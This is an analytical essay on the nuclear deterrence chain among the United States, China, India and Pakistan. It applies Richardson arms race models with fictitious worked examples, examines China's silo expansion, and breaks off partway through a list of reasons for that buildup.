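# Deterrence chains linking the United States, China, India and Pakistan, and whether AI competition would spread in the same way

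## Four nuclear states and the idea of a strategic chain

The United States, China, India and Pakistan, four of the world's nine nuclear-armed states, are linked by a chain of rivalries. Pakistan responds to India, India to Pakistan and China, and China to India and the United States. Einhorn and Sidhu (2017) described these links in *The Strategic Chain*, a Brookings Institution report, and argued that nobody can understand or manage any of these rivalries by looking at two states alone.

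A dyad is a pair of states that deter or arm against each other. A strategic chain is a series of dyads that share members, so that a change in one dyad can alter the next. Each directed relation in the chain, such as India responding to China, is a link. If the idea is right, an American decision about missile defence could change what Pakistan builds by affecting first Chinese and then Indian decisions, even though the United States does not regard Pakistan as a threat and Pakistan plans its nuclear forces around India. A similar question about artificial intelligence is whether American and Chinese spending on it pushes India to spend, and whether India's spending then pushes Pakistan to do the same.

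### Deterrence and what unsettles it

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that would leave the attacker worse off. Between nuclear states, that threat depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with the nuclear weapons that survive a nuclear attack. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) consider the wish to keep this capability perhaps the most important reason nuclear-armed states modernise their arsenals.

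Counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's weapons rather than its cities to limit retaliation, threatens that capability directly. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) are warheads carried on a single missile, each with its own target. They make counterforce easier because one incoming missile can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos. They also help a retaliating state overwhelm missile defences, so one state can see them as protective while another sees them as a threat.

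Missile defence, the use of interceptors to destroy missiles or warheads in flight, may seem threatening to a state with a small arsenal. Suppose such a state has 100 warheads and expects to lose 90 of them in a first strike. If the attacker's interceptors can stop eight of the ten that survive, only two get through, and the smaller state has a reason to build more warheads, hide them better or put several on each missile. Zhao Tong, the Chinese scholar who wrote the Brookings project's paper on China, listed missile defence among China's foremost concerns, together with long-range conventional weapons that could hit its nuclear forces quickly.

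A policy of no first use is a promise to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. Such a promise is easy to make, and rivals have to decide whether to believe it.

The chain rests on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* describes the usual result as a spiral of hostility that leaves neither side better off. Scholars disagree about how dependable the spiral is. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always in the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. He contrasts this with offence-defence theory, which holds that the dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking. If Rosato is right, a link between great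 powers should never stay weak for long. Under offence-defence theory it might, for instance between two states whose forces are suited to little besides retaliation. China and India could be such a pair, and if the link between them is weak, US actions toward China will have little effect on Pakistan through India.

### The four arsenals

The warhead counts below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. The entries on doctrine and rivals draw mainly on Einhorn and Sidhu.

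| State | Military stockpile | Deployed warheads | Declared doctrine | Main nuclear rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 3,700 | about 1,770 | No pledge of no first use; extends deterrence to allies | Russia and China; also North Korea |
| China | about 620 | perhaps 34 | No first use, reaffirmed in November 2025; forces at the minimum level that national security requires | United States first; India second |
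| India | about 190 | perhaps 12 | No first use; a minimal, survivable force for assured retaliation | Pakistan and China |
| Pakistan | about 170 | none | No pledge of no first use; "credible minimum deterrence" with weapons of many ranges and yields | India |

The stockpile column excludes about 1,342 retired American warheads awaiting dismantlement, which would bring the US total to 5,042. All the figures are approximate. Kristensen and Korda base them on observations of each state's forces and estimates of its fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium used in warheads. The numbers for deployed Chinese and Indian warheads are especially uncertain.

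China, India and Pakistan together hold about 980 warheads, roughly a quarter of the American stockpile. The United States has about six times as many as China, and China has more than three times as many as India, while India and Pakistan are nearly level. So neither China nor India has matched the larger arsenal it worries about. If the chain works, states must be responding to each other by adding warheads incrementally, or by changing the kinds of weapons they build and how they protect them.

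The states' declared doctrines also need careful reading. The United States did not review its nuclear posture in 2025, so its stated policy rests on older documents. China repeats its promise of no first use, while the US Defense Department reports that it is preparing to launch on warning of an attack, before incoming warheads land. Syed Muhammad Ali, who wrote the Pakistani paper for Brookings, reported that Pakistan does not trust India's declared doctrine at all, and a pledge that a rival does not believe will do little to weaken the link between them.

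### Where the idea came from

An idea similar to the strategic chain had appeared a few years earlier. In *Strategic Stability in the Second Nuclear Age*, a 2014 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Koblentz argued that most of the established nuclear states face several potential adversaries at once, so a change in one state's policy "can have a cascading effect on the other states". Michael Krepon noted in *Triangular Nuclear Competitions* (Arms Control Wonk, 2015) that Koblentz calls three-sided competitions "trilemmas". In a security trilemma, steps taken against one rival make a third state less safe. Sood (2022), in *Managing the China, India and Pakistan Nuclear Trilemma*, traces the word to a 2013 work by Brooks and Rapp-Hooper.

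India, for example, wants missile submarines so that it could still retaliate after a Chinese attack. But the scholar Yogesh Joshi, whose argument appears in The Diplomat's *Triangles of Instability*, thinks Pakistan's leaders fear that India would use the same submarines for a first strike on Pakistani weapons. A side effect like this on a third country is part of a chain only if that country's reaction, or the reaction of the next country affected, sets off another.

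Robert Einhorn, a former US State Department official, and W.P.S. Sidhu of New York University examined that larger claim in a 15-month project for Brookings. They brought together former senior officials and scholars from all four states, who spoke for themselves rather than their governments. The group included Khalid Kidwai, who had spent more than 15 years running the Strategic Plans Division, the body in charge of Pakistan's nuclear planning, and Ajit Bhavnani, an early head of India's Strategic Forces Command.

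At the first meeting, in Beijing in March 2016, participants discussed a paper on each state's strategic outlook, written by a scholar from that state. In Doha that May they went through proposals for greater stability, and in Washington in October they worked on the final report and concluded that the chain had been a useful idea. Discussions about one dyad interested people from the others. The format also led participants to ask whether all four states could adopt measures that two of them already had, and this produced several of their agreed recommendations. They also outlined how the chain could work. American missile defence or long-range conventional weapons could provoke a Chinese reaction, which could lead to an Indian one, which could affect Pakistan's choices.

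The project consulted experts but did not test the idea of a chain. Nobody derived a prediction from it and compared that with what the four states had built, or estimated what India would have done if China's arsenal had not changed. The project did address the right question, which is how far ties to third countries, rather than largely unrelated causes, hold back restraint. But the evidence that Einhorn and Sidhu offer for the concept's value is mostly that senior people kept attending and agreed on a list. That is decent evidence that the concept helps experts discuss the problem, but weak evidence that weapons programmes behave this way.

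The national papers also tend to present each state's forces as a response to what other states have done. The Indian paper describes India as a reluctant power that Pakistan forced to act in the 1980s. The Pakistani paper traces its country's programme to India's 1974 test and calls it "reactive and defensive". The Chinese paper presents much of China's modernisation as a response to American technologies, while the American paper denies that US missile defences are aimed at China or Russia. Each account may be sincere, but any government would like others to believe that it is only responding, so former officials' claims to this effect about their own countries should carry little weight.

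Some remarks do not fit the idea that every nuclear programme is a response to a rival's, and these probably deserve more weight. Rajesh Rajagopalan, the Indian author, wrote that India had not responded to Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons or to the pace at which Pakistan was making warheads. Zhao wrote that China sometimes develops a nuclear technology simply to master it, because it believes it must not lag behind other major powers.

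The idea has persisted nonetheless. *Stability at the Nuclear Edge* (Wieninger and Malji, 2026) treats the growing entanglement of China, India and Pakistan as a complication for American deterrence and for the protection Washington promises its allies.

### Dyads, triangles and the missing Russia

Analysts could instead treat each pair of states separately, as they did with the United States and the Soviet Union. Sood recalls that Cold War arms control rested on a two-player model that ignored the British, French and Chinese arsenals as marginal. If this approach is enough, a change between Washington and Beijing should have little effect on India and Pakistan. The approach has some merit. Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk, attributed Pakistan's rising nuclear requirements to its border dispute with India, which has stronger conventional forces, and Pakistan would have that motive even without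 China.

Dalton's *Strategic Triangle* (2013) instead describes a triangle with China at the apex, a competitive side running to India and a cooperative side running to Pakistan. In a simple chain, China affects Pakistan only by alarming India, but in the triangle it can also strengthen Pakistan directly, so that India faces pressure from both countries. China had helped Pakistan's weapons programme in the past, but Dalton found that claims of continuing help rested largely on inference. Thakur's *The Nuclear Chain Binding China, India, and Pakistan in a Tight Embrace* adds that the Cold War had no parallel to three nuclear states with shared borders and major territorial disputes.

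The triangle's weakness is that it leaves out the United States, although Dalton himself says that the United States and Russia are the primary drivers of China's nuclear forces and that India is a secondary concern. In 2020, The Diplomat described two triangles that meet at China, one with India and Pakistan and the other with the United States and Russia. Sood uses the same two triangles and stresses that China's growing capability is the main driver for India, while India's is a minor consideration for China. If so, China's response to India is much weaker than the other links in the simplest form of the chain, and effects should run mostly from the United States towards Pakistan and seldom back.

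Sood, who took part in the Brookings project, accepts several of these descriptions. He writes that dyads join into chains and that some of the connections are tighter than others. That seems the most sensible position, though it settles little until someone specifies how tight each connection is.

Einhorn and Sidhu acknowledged that Russia might well have belonged in their chain. They left it out to keep the project manageable and to avoid the difficult state of US–Russian relations at the time. The choice is understandable, but the United States measures itself most closely against Russia's stockpile of about 4,400 warheads. Starting the chain in Washington can therefore make an American reaction look like a first cause.

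The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is an example. The treaty barred the United States and Russia from having ground-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Russia deployed a cruise missile that the United States said violated the treaty. The United States withdrew in 2019, partly for that reason and partly because China, which had never signed, was building up its own missiles. The United States was then free to place such missiles in Asia. The Diplomat suggested that China might respond by protecting its nuclear forces better, and that India might then want new capabilities too. Russia's actions set off much of this sequence. Russia also supplies the two countries in the middle of the chain, having sold the S-400 air-defence system to both China and India.

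### Three conditions for a real chain

Four states can all arm at the same time without one state's buildup causing another's. A buildup spreads along the chain only if three conditions hold.

1. Each state reacts to the one before it. Timing alone is poor evidence, since all four have been modernising for years. The type of weapon can reveal more: India's Agni-V missile flies more than 5,000 kilometres, much further than India needs to hit Pakistan.

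2. The reaction is large enough to matter to the next state. If China answered American interceptors only by making its existing missiles harder to find, Indian planners might see nothing new to answer. A large number of extra warheads on missiles that could reach Delhi would be another matter.

3. The reaction would not have happened anyway. The action-reaction explanation treats a buildup as an answer to a rival's forces. Its competitor points to domestic drivers, causes inside the state such as leaders' ambitions, military services, laboratories, prestige and budgets. Kristensen and Korda list several causes of modernisation that need no new move by a rival, among them ageing weapons, the desire for new capabilities and corporate lobbying. If India would have built a given missile in any case, then Pakistan's answer to it is a reaction to India alone, and China has passed nothing along.

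## How a buildup passes from state to state in arms race models

Whether a buildup passes along a chain depends on how strongly each state reacts to the one before it and how much that state would have built anyway. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson included both quantities in a pair of equations he published in 1919. Much of the later modelling of arms races either extends his equations or starts from their flaws.

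### Richardson's equations for two states

Let x stand for one state's arms and y for its rival's. Richardson wrote their rates of change as

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The term ky makes x grow faster the more arms the rival has, and the reaction coefficient k sets how much faster. The term −αx is damping, which Richardson understood as the fatigue and expense of keeping up a large force. The constant g, which he called grievance, covers whatever would lead the state to arm even if its rival had nothing, and it is negative when the state is content. For the other state, l, β and h correspond to k, α and g. Domestic drivers have no separate term, so they are mostly included in g.

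If the rival adds one unit of arms and keeps it, the first state builds until the extra damping cancels the extra reaction, which happens once it has added k/α units. This response ratio is the reaction coefficient, k, divided by the damping coefficient, α. If k is 0.1 per year and α is 0.2 per year, the ratio is 0.5. Damping also sets the pace of the reaction, about 63% of which arrives within 1/α years, or five years in this case.

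When both states react, an addition by one prompts the other to add arms, which prompts the first to add more. With ratios of 0.5 and 0.8, one extra unit on one side leads that side to add another 0.4 units, then 0.16, then 0.064, and its total approaches 1.67 units. These further additions shrink only if the product of the two ratios is below 1. This is equivalent to Richardson's condition, αβ > kl. The pair returns to a balance after any disturbance if the condition holds, but has no such balance if it fails. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, warns against confusing this kind of stability with strategic stability, since a race without limit could end in bankruptcy as well as in war.

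Richardson was troubled that, in his model, two states that are both content (g and h both negative) can still race each other if their reactions are strong enough and they hold enough arms. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes on the equations, quotes his conclusion that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness.

The same notes reproduce Richardson's test on the years before 1914. He treated France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other, and assumed that both sides had the same coefficients. Their combined defence budgets rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. When he plotted each year's increase against the total, the four points lay close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.73 per year. On his assumptions, the slope equals k − α, so a positive slope means that reaction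 outweighed damping and the race was unstable.

The close fit proves little, because the four points determine the difference between k and α but not the value of either. The line would look the same if neither alliance reacted to the other (k = 0) and each one's existing spending drove its own further increases (α = −0.73). Smith describes this as an identification problem and adds another version of it, in which two states that are both responding to a third can appear to be responding to each other. This is a serious difficulty in a chain of four states.

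Richardson also tried a version in which a state reacts to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. The response ratio then becomes K/(K + α), where K is the strength of the reaction to the gap. This ratio is always below 1, so the two states' arms levels always settle. Richardson judged this version inadequate because arms races do occur, though he had no doubt that such rivalry has some effect.

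### A chain that runs one way

For any number of states, the equations take the form dx/dt = Ax + b, where x lists each state's arms and b lists each state's grievances. A is a matrix, a square table of coefficients with one row and one column for each state. The entry in India's row and China's column is the coefficient for India's reaction to China, and a zero there would mean that India ignores China. The diagonal entries are each state's damping, with a minus sign. Dividing each row by that state's damping turns the reaction coefficients into response ratios.

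Suppose, purely for illustration, that China responds to the United States with a ratio of 0.5, India to China with 0.3 and Pakistan to India with 0.8, and that no country responds in the other direction. If the United States adds 100 units and keeps them, China ends up adding 50, India 15 and Pakistan 12. Pakistan's increase is the American increase multiplied by all three ratios (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.12), so halving any one ratio would halve Pakistan's increase, and setting any one to zero would eliminate it.

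The multiplication works even when the states' buildups are measured in different units. If the United States adds interceptors and China responds with warheads, the ratio of 0.5 means that China adds half a warhead for each interceptor. The multiplication does require India to react to the same quantity that China increased, in this case warheads.

A chain like this always settles as long as every state has some damping. Once the American level is fixed, only China's own arms can still change in China's equation, so China approaches its new level. India then responds to a nearly constant Chinese level and settles too, and Pakistan eventually does the same in response to India. In matrix terms, all the reaction coefficients lie on one side of the diagonal, so the system's growth rates are the damping coefficients with minus signs, which are all negative.

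However, a buildup can settle without fading along the chain. With a ratio of 2 at every link, the same 100 American units would lead to 200 in China, 400 in India and 800 in Pakistan, and then the buildup would stop.

The buildup would also spread slowly. Suppose damping is 0.2 per year in all three states. Five years after the American increase, China has added about 32 of its eventual 50 units, India 4 of its 15 and Pakistan 1 of its 12. After fifteen years China is almost finished, while Pakistan has added about 7. Anyone who looked for an effect on Pakistan within a few years of an American decision would probably find nothing, even if the chain was working as described.

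### What feedback adds

India and Pakistan obviously watch each other, so a one-way chain leaves something out. Let India also respond to Pakistan with a ratio of 0.5, and China to India with 0.1, while the American increase stays fixed at 100. The new levels have to satisfy three equations at once:

China = 50 + 0.1 × India

India = 0.3 × China + 0.5 × Pakistan

Pakistan = 0.8 × India

Substituting the last equation into the one above it gives India = 0.3 × China + 0.4 × India, so India's increase is half of China's.

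| Fictitious case, United States adds 100 | China | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 50 | 15 | 12 |
| India also responds to Pakistan (0.5) | 50 | 25 | 20 |
| China also responds to India (0.1) | about 53 | about 26 | about 21 |

Nearly all of the change comes from India and Pakistan reacting to each other, which magnifies China's effect on India by two-thirds. China's direct effect on India is no stronger than before, and China's weak reaction to India adds only about 5% to every figure.

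The condition for these three states to settle follows from the fact that India belongs to both dyads. Call the product of the two ratios in the China–India dyad p, and the product in the India–Pakistan dyad q. One extra unit in India leads China to add some arms, and India answers those with p units. It also leads Pakistan to add some, and India answers those with q. So each unit comes back to India as p + q units, and the echoes die out only if

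p + q < 1

The three-party version of the equations in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, a Hamburg working paper by Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, gives the same result. If China and Pakistan do not react to each other, the last term of its characteristic equation, whose solutions are the system's growth rates, is proportional to 1 − p − q. When no reaction is negative, every disturbance dies away if and only if that quantity is above zero. In the example, p is 0.03 and q is 0.4, so the quantity is 0.57 and disturbances die away.

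Suppose p is 0.6 and q is 0.5. Each dyad on its own would settle, with a total effect of 2.5 times the original disturbance in the first and twice in the second. When the dyads share a member, p and q add up to 1.1, so each round of reactions is larger than the last and the three states never reach a balance. An analyst who studied the dyads separately would miss this instability. Smith makes the general point that three countries can be unstable even when every pair among them is stable, and this is the simplest way for that to happen.

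An arms race can be unstable in these models and still grow slowly. With damping of 0.2 per year in all three states, a sum of 1.1 means that arms eventually grow by about 1% a year and double in roughly seventy years. Budgets, governments and technologies would change many times before then.

If the United States reacts to China as well, a third dyad joins in. With s as the product of the ratios between those two, the condition becomes

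p < (1 − s)(1 − q)

If s is 0.6 and q is 0.4, the rivalries at both ends of the chain are fairly intense, but the four states still settle as long as p stays below 0.24. Since p is a product, a weak response in one direction is enough to keep it small. If Sood is right that India is a minor consideration for China, the rivalries at the two ends would barely intensify each other, even if India responded strongly to China.

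### Rivals on every side, and allies

The pattern of rivalries matters as much as their strength. Suppose every reaction has the same response ratio. Two states settle if it is below 1. Three states in a line settle if it is below about 0.71, and three that all react to each other settle only if it is below 0.5, because each now has two rivals to answer. (Beckmann and colleagues carry the two-state limit over to this last case, which cannot be right.)

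*Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race* (Hunter, 1980) compares three arrangements of three states. When each state was hostile to the other two, the race escalated without limit because each had to fear an alliance of the others. When two were openly allied against the third, arms rose until the weaker side approached parity, and then both sides reduced them. When one state had secret treaties with each of the others, it cut its arms at once, while the other two increased theirs and then reduced them, as in the second case. Hunter concluded that two-sided races would not escalate without limit if states did not fear third-party alliances.

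The Asian end of the chain is closer to two against one, with India facing both China and Pakistan, than to all against all, because Pakistan has little reason to fear a joint attack by China and India. But India has about 190 warheads, far fewer than the roughly 790 its two rivals hold together, and its declared aim is assured retaliation, which does not require parity. Hunter's turning point may therefore never come, or India may stop its buildup long before it.

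An alliance can also reverse the sign of a reaction. Beckmann and colleagues point out that a state may arm less when its ally arms more, because it can rely on the ally's forces. Suppose, again with fictitious numbers, that Pakistan responds to China with a ratio of −0.1 in the one-way chain. China's 50 extra units then reduce Pakistan's increase from 12 to 7. In Dalton's triangle, China can instead strengthen Pakistan directly, which would add to the 12.

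Šiljak (1976), in *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, proved that if a race is stable, weakening or removing any of the reactions in it cannot make it unstable or raise the level at which any state settles. His test for stability is whether each state can be given a positive weight so that its damping, times its weight, exceeds the weighted sum of the reactions it provokes in others. Removing a reaction makes this condition easier to satisfy. On this result, a US–China agreement that weakened China's reaction to American forces in a stable race would not destabilize the race or raise the levels at which India and Pakistan settle.

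The same does not hold for adding or strengthening ties, as the dyads with products of 0.6 and 0.5 show. Šiljak acknowledged that outsiders might react more strongly to two states once they had formed an alliance, a case his proof does not cover. The proof also assumes that no reaction is negative. Beckmann and colleagues give an example in which two states would race without limit until a third, perhaps a peacekeeper, reduces the arms of both as it gets more involved. The race then becomes a repeating cycle, but it would again grow without limit if the third party withdrew.

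In a more elaborate three-party model, each party can feel differently about each of the others and responds to changes in hostility rather than to the level of hostility. In the reported example, only 13% of 100 trials with randomly drawn coefficients settled down. That figure depends heavily on the range of coefficients used, which included strong reactions in both directions, so it is weak evidence of how often real rivalries escalate out of control. The trials do show how much the outcome depends on coefficients that nobody knows well.

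In a simpler variant in the same paper, which is more relevant to the chain, a state responds to how fast its rival is building rather than to how much its rival has. If the chain runs one way, the state's arms return to their normal level once the rival stops building. China would build up in response to the United States and then fall back, as would India in response to China and Pakistan in response to India. An American buildup would therefore cause no lasting increase in any of the three.

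Estimating the matrix's coefficients for real countries has proved hard. Richardson assigned them himself for ten nations in 1935, based on what he followed in the press and on the radio. A more recent version covers thirteen countries, including all four in the chain, and measures how strongly they react to each other by counting hostile acts in news reports from 2017. Its strongest cluster contains India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, while the United States, China and Russia form another. Grouping the United Kingdom with India and Pakistan suggests that hostile acts in the news are a poor measure of how countries react to each other's arms. This version also doesn't set values for the damping terms, so it provides no response ratios.

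### Slow reactions

Governments take years to notice a rival's programme, debate it and build a response. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, added this lag to the two-state equations as a fixed delay and calculated how long it can be before the arms levels of a stable pair start to swing in ever wider cycles. They also found that Hill's earlier limit was three times too high.

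For the fictitious India–Pakistan dyad above, with damping of 0.2 per year and ratios of 0.5 and 0.8, their formula puts the limit on reaction time at about 4.8 years. Major weapons programmes often take longer. Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond some reaction time peace is impossible even if both sides want it.

That conclusion assumes that the delay applies to a state's own damping as well as to its reaction to the rival, so a government restrains itself according to the arms it had years ago. Under the same assumption, even the arms level of a state with no rival would begin to swing if the delay passed 7.9 years. If damping is immediate and only the reactions to rivals are late, the delay no longer makes the system unstable. *Sub-homogeneous positive monotone systems are insensitive to heterogeneous time-varying delays* (2014) proves that a linear system of this kind, with no negative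 reactions, is stable under any bounded delay if it is stable without one. *Asymptotic Stability and Decay Rates of Homogeneous Positive Systems* (2014) extends this to some unbounded delays.

Real governments are somewhere in between. They know their own current stockpiles, but missiles they ordered ten years ago keep arriving. A long chain with slow reactions will therefore respond late, and it may overshoot if governments find it hard to cancel existing orders.

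### States that make choices

Richardson's equations leave out deliberate choice. Smith quotes him as saying that they describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A government that did stop to think might see that its rival would match whatever it built, and decide not to spend the money.

*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two states that each decide, in every period, whether to buy another unit of arms, adding to those they already have. Each state then sees what the other did and decides whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least m times as many units as the defender, where m is greater than 1, so a high m favours defence.

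Two equally matched states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. If m, the ratio needed to win, is 1.5, they stop at three units each. At two each, one more unit would give a state a winning ratio of 3 to 2, but at three each it would give only 4 to 3. If m is 3, they stop at one unit each, and if m is 1.1, they continue to eleven. They may instead fight at the outset because building to a safe level would be too expensive.

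Arms races are less predictable when the states want different things. Fearon models one state that wants territory and another that wants only security. Neither can be certain what the other will build, and war is possible if the first arms while the second does not. In each of his five numerical examples, however, there was at least a 97% chance that the security-seeking state would build one unit, its rival would build none, and the race would end there.

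When states choose whether to build, the response ratio can be zero for a small increase and then jump for a larger one. Suppose m is 1.5 and both states have five units. If one somehow acquires a sixth, the other does nothing, because a seventh would still not be enough for a successful attack. If the first state then acquires a seventh, the other almost certainly builds, provided it cares enough about the future or arms are cheap.

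A threshold like this could stop a buildup partway along the chain. If India ignored any Chinese increase below 60 units, the American increase of 100, which leads China to add 50, would have no effect on India or Pakistan. An American increase of 200 would lead China to add 100, and India would respond. Multiplying average ratios would give the wrong result in both cases. Smith reports a related argument by Brito and Intriligator that where military technology brings increasing returns, there may be several possible balances, and arms control might move states from a high balance to a low one.

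Fearon's game has only two players, so it describes a single pair of states better than a chain. Feedback can still occur when states choose how much to arm. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) presents a later model in which arming to deter makes peace less valuable to the state that pays for it, which leads its rival to arm more in turn.

### Spending, weapons and what the chain can still show

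Tests of Richardson's equations have mostly used data on military spending. Smith notes that states differ in how much capability they get for their money, and that the results can change with the exchange rate used to compare budgets. He finds only limited evidence that equations of this type are stable over time.

In a nuclear chain, a single number for "China's arms" may hide a break between one link and the next. Suppose China responds to American interceptors with missiles that are useful only against the United States, while India worries about Chinese missiles that can hit Delhi. An analyst could correctly measure a response ratio of 0.5 for China and 0.3 for India, multiply them, and predict an Indian response to the interceptors that would not occur, because the two ratios describe different weapons. This seems a more damaging objection to the simple arithmetic than the objection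 that it leaves out choice, since it would apply even if governments reacted as mechanically as Richardson supposed.

So the exact multiplication fails unless the reactions are roughly proportional and concern the same weapons. Unlimited growth is also doubtful, since governments can stop at a level they consider safe. Two other results hold under weaker assumptions. First, a buildup still spreads no further along the chain if one state does not react, whether governments calculate or merely react. Pakistan might act early, but only because it expects India to respond to China. Second, linking two stable dyads is still dangerous when one state must answer two rivals with the same forces, because each rival sees everything that state builds.

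## Why China is expanding its nuclear arsenal

The first link in the chain runs from the United States to China, whose stockpile has roughly tripled since 2020, from the low 200s to about 620 warheads. One explanation is that American missile defences, conventional weapons and sensors have made a small arsenal vulnerable. If so, China is responding to an American buildup with its own, and India may react in turn. Another explanation is that Chinese leaders mainly want the status that a large arsenal brings. In that case, India may still react to China, but the chain does not begin with the United States.

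### How American weapons could make China build more

American interceptors most threaten China's ability to retaliate if a first strike has already destroyed much of its arsenal. Conventional precision weapons would add to the damage from such a strike, and better sensors would help the attacker find mobile missiles. China can respond by adding missiles, protecting them better or launching them before the attack arrives.

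Suppose each missile carries one warhead and China wants ten to land. If a share s of its missiles get off the ground and the interceptors can stop d warheads, the number of missiles China needs is

(10 + d) / s

The table applies this to an invented force of 100 missiles.

| Fictitious case | Missiles that get off the ground, of 100 | Warheads the interceptors can stop | Warheads that land | Missiles China needs for ten to land |
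|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Better US sensors and precision weapons | 10 | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| More interceptors as well | 10 | 20 | 0 | 300 |
| China can also launch half its force on warning | 55 | 20 | 35 | 55 |

The response ratio for missile defence in this calculation is 1/s, where s is the share of China's missiles that get off the ground. For each extra warhead the United States can stop, China needs ten more missiles if s is 10%, but fewer than two if it is 55%. China's reaction to interceptors should therefore weaken as its missiles become less vulnerable. Launching on warning would help China more than tripling its force would, though a false alarm could then start a nuclear war. A government that cared only about retaliation would have good reason to slow its buildup once its warning system worked.

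Neither Washington nor Beijing knows how many Chinese missiles would survive an American first strike, or how many of those American interceptors would stop. A cautious planner in Beijing would assume that few missiles would survive and that the interceptors work well, so China could greatly expand its arsenal even if American weapons are not very effective.

### What China has built

China began building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts in March 2020. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) count 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin, spaced about three kilometres apart. They call this construction, together with 30 new silos elsewhere for an older missile, the largest expansion of China's arsenal ever. The survey is part of the Federation of American Scientists' Nuclear Notebook series, and its two lead authors also produce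 the SIPRI estimates.

| Weapon | Type | Estimated force | Within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-31 class, in the new fields | Solid-fuel intercontinental missile | 320 silos, many perhaps empty | Most of the continental United States |
| DF-5 | Liquid-fuel intercontinental missile, some with up to five warheads | 48 silos when construction ends, up from 18 | Continental United States |
| DF-41 | Road-mobile intercontinental missile, up to three warheads | About 28 launchers | Continental United States |
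| JL-3 | Submarine missile, range about 10,000 km | Six submarines with 12 tubes each | Northwestern United States, from northern Chinese waters |
| DF-26 | Road-mobile missile, nuclear or conventional, range about 4,000 km | About 300 launchers, perhaps 100 nuclear warheads | Guam, all of India, much of Russia |

The silo fields fit the survivability argument well. They lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. An attacker that assigned two nuclear warheads to each of the 320 silos would use 640, more than a third of the warheads the United States has deployed. It would have to hit the empty silos too, unless it knew which silos were empty.

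China is also working on early warning. The US Department of Defense, in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), describes Chinese satellites that can reportedly detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. It also describes a December 2024 exercise in which China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, as it would have to if it launched on warning. Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious. They think China might want the same equipment to disperse its forces in a crisis, and they see little evidence that it has abandoned its no-first-use policy.

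### How fast the stockpile is growing

The Department of Defense put China's stockpile in the "low 600s through 2024" and reported slower warhead production than in previous years, but kept its forecast of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. From 620 in early 2026, China would have to add 76 warheads a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, or 95 a year to reach it by the beginning of 2030. The Federation's estimate rose by only about 20 between March 2025 and July 2026.

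Kristensen and colleagues question the forecast's method, which appears to extend the 2019–2023 growth rate to 2030. The same rate would produce 1,500 warheads by 2035, a figure the Pentagon published in 2022 and has since dropped. They can also match the current warhead count to the forces they observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of those silos, but Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, had not found enough evidence of this in commercial satellite images. He acknowledges that the Pentagon may have relied on human sources or intercepted signals.

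American forecasts of China's nuclear stockpile have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice what the Pentagon counted that year. In 2020 the Pentagon predicted that the stockpile would double within a decade, but it tripled in about five years. China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, so it could reach that number by 2030. Going far beyond that would require new plutonium, and the two Chinese reactors that could produce it are behind schedule.

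The recent slowdown is therefore probably not due to a shortage of material. China may have made warheads faster than it could field missiles to carry them, and corruption has caused problems with the missiles, including silo lids that did not work properly. Neither problem has anything to do with American forces, so a change in the arsenal's growth rate isn't necessarily a response to Washington.

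### Fear of American weapons

*The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan 2023) uses Chinese-language sources to examine how Chinese strategists discuss these threats. It calls the security dilemma entangled because both nuclear and conventional weapons contribute to it. As the region's conventional balance shifted and the United States developed lower-yield nuclear weapons, Chinese strategists grew more afraid that the United States would use a few nuclear weapons in a war. They also came to believe that American non-nuclear weapons could threaten China's nuclear forces. The paper concludes that China is changing its forces to protect its ability to retaliate, but it finds limited evidence of a change in China's nuclear strategy.

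In their account, China is also responding with cyber weapons, electronic warfare and anti-satellite weapons, all of which could disable American missile defences. China had destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007. Such weapons could reduce the number of warheads China needs, so it could react strongly to those defences without a matching increase in its stockpile.

This explanation would be less convincing if China kept adding warheads at the same pace after its missiles were safe from attack and its early warning was reliable. It would be even less convincing if China built a force large and accurate enough to threaten most American missiles, but China has nothing close to that yet.

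### Xi Jinping's political aims

Despite the concern about missile defence in his Brookings paper, Zhao Tong does not think it explains the recent buildup. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, accepts that American weapons have influenced Chinese thinking and offers four reasons why they are unlikely to be the main cause:

- China did not expand like this after Ronald Reagan announced his Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, or after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and later American improvements were gradual.
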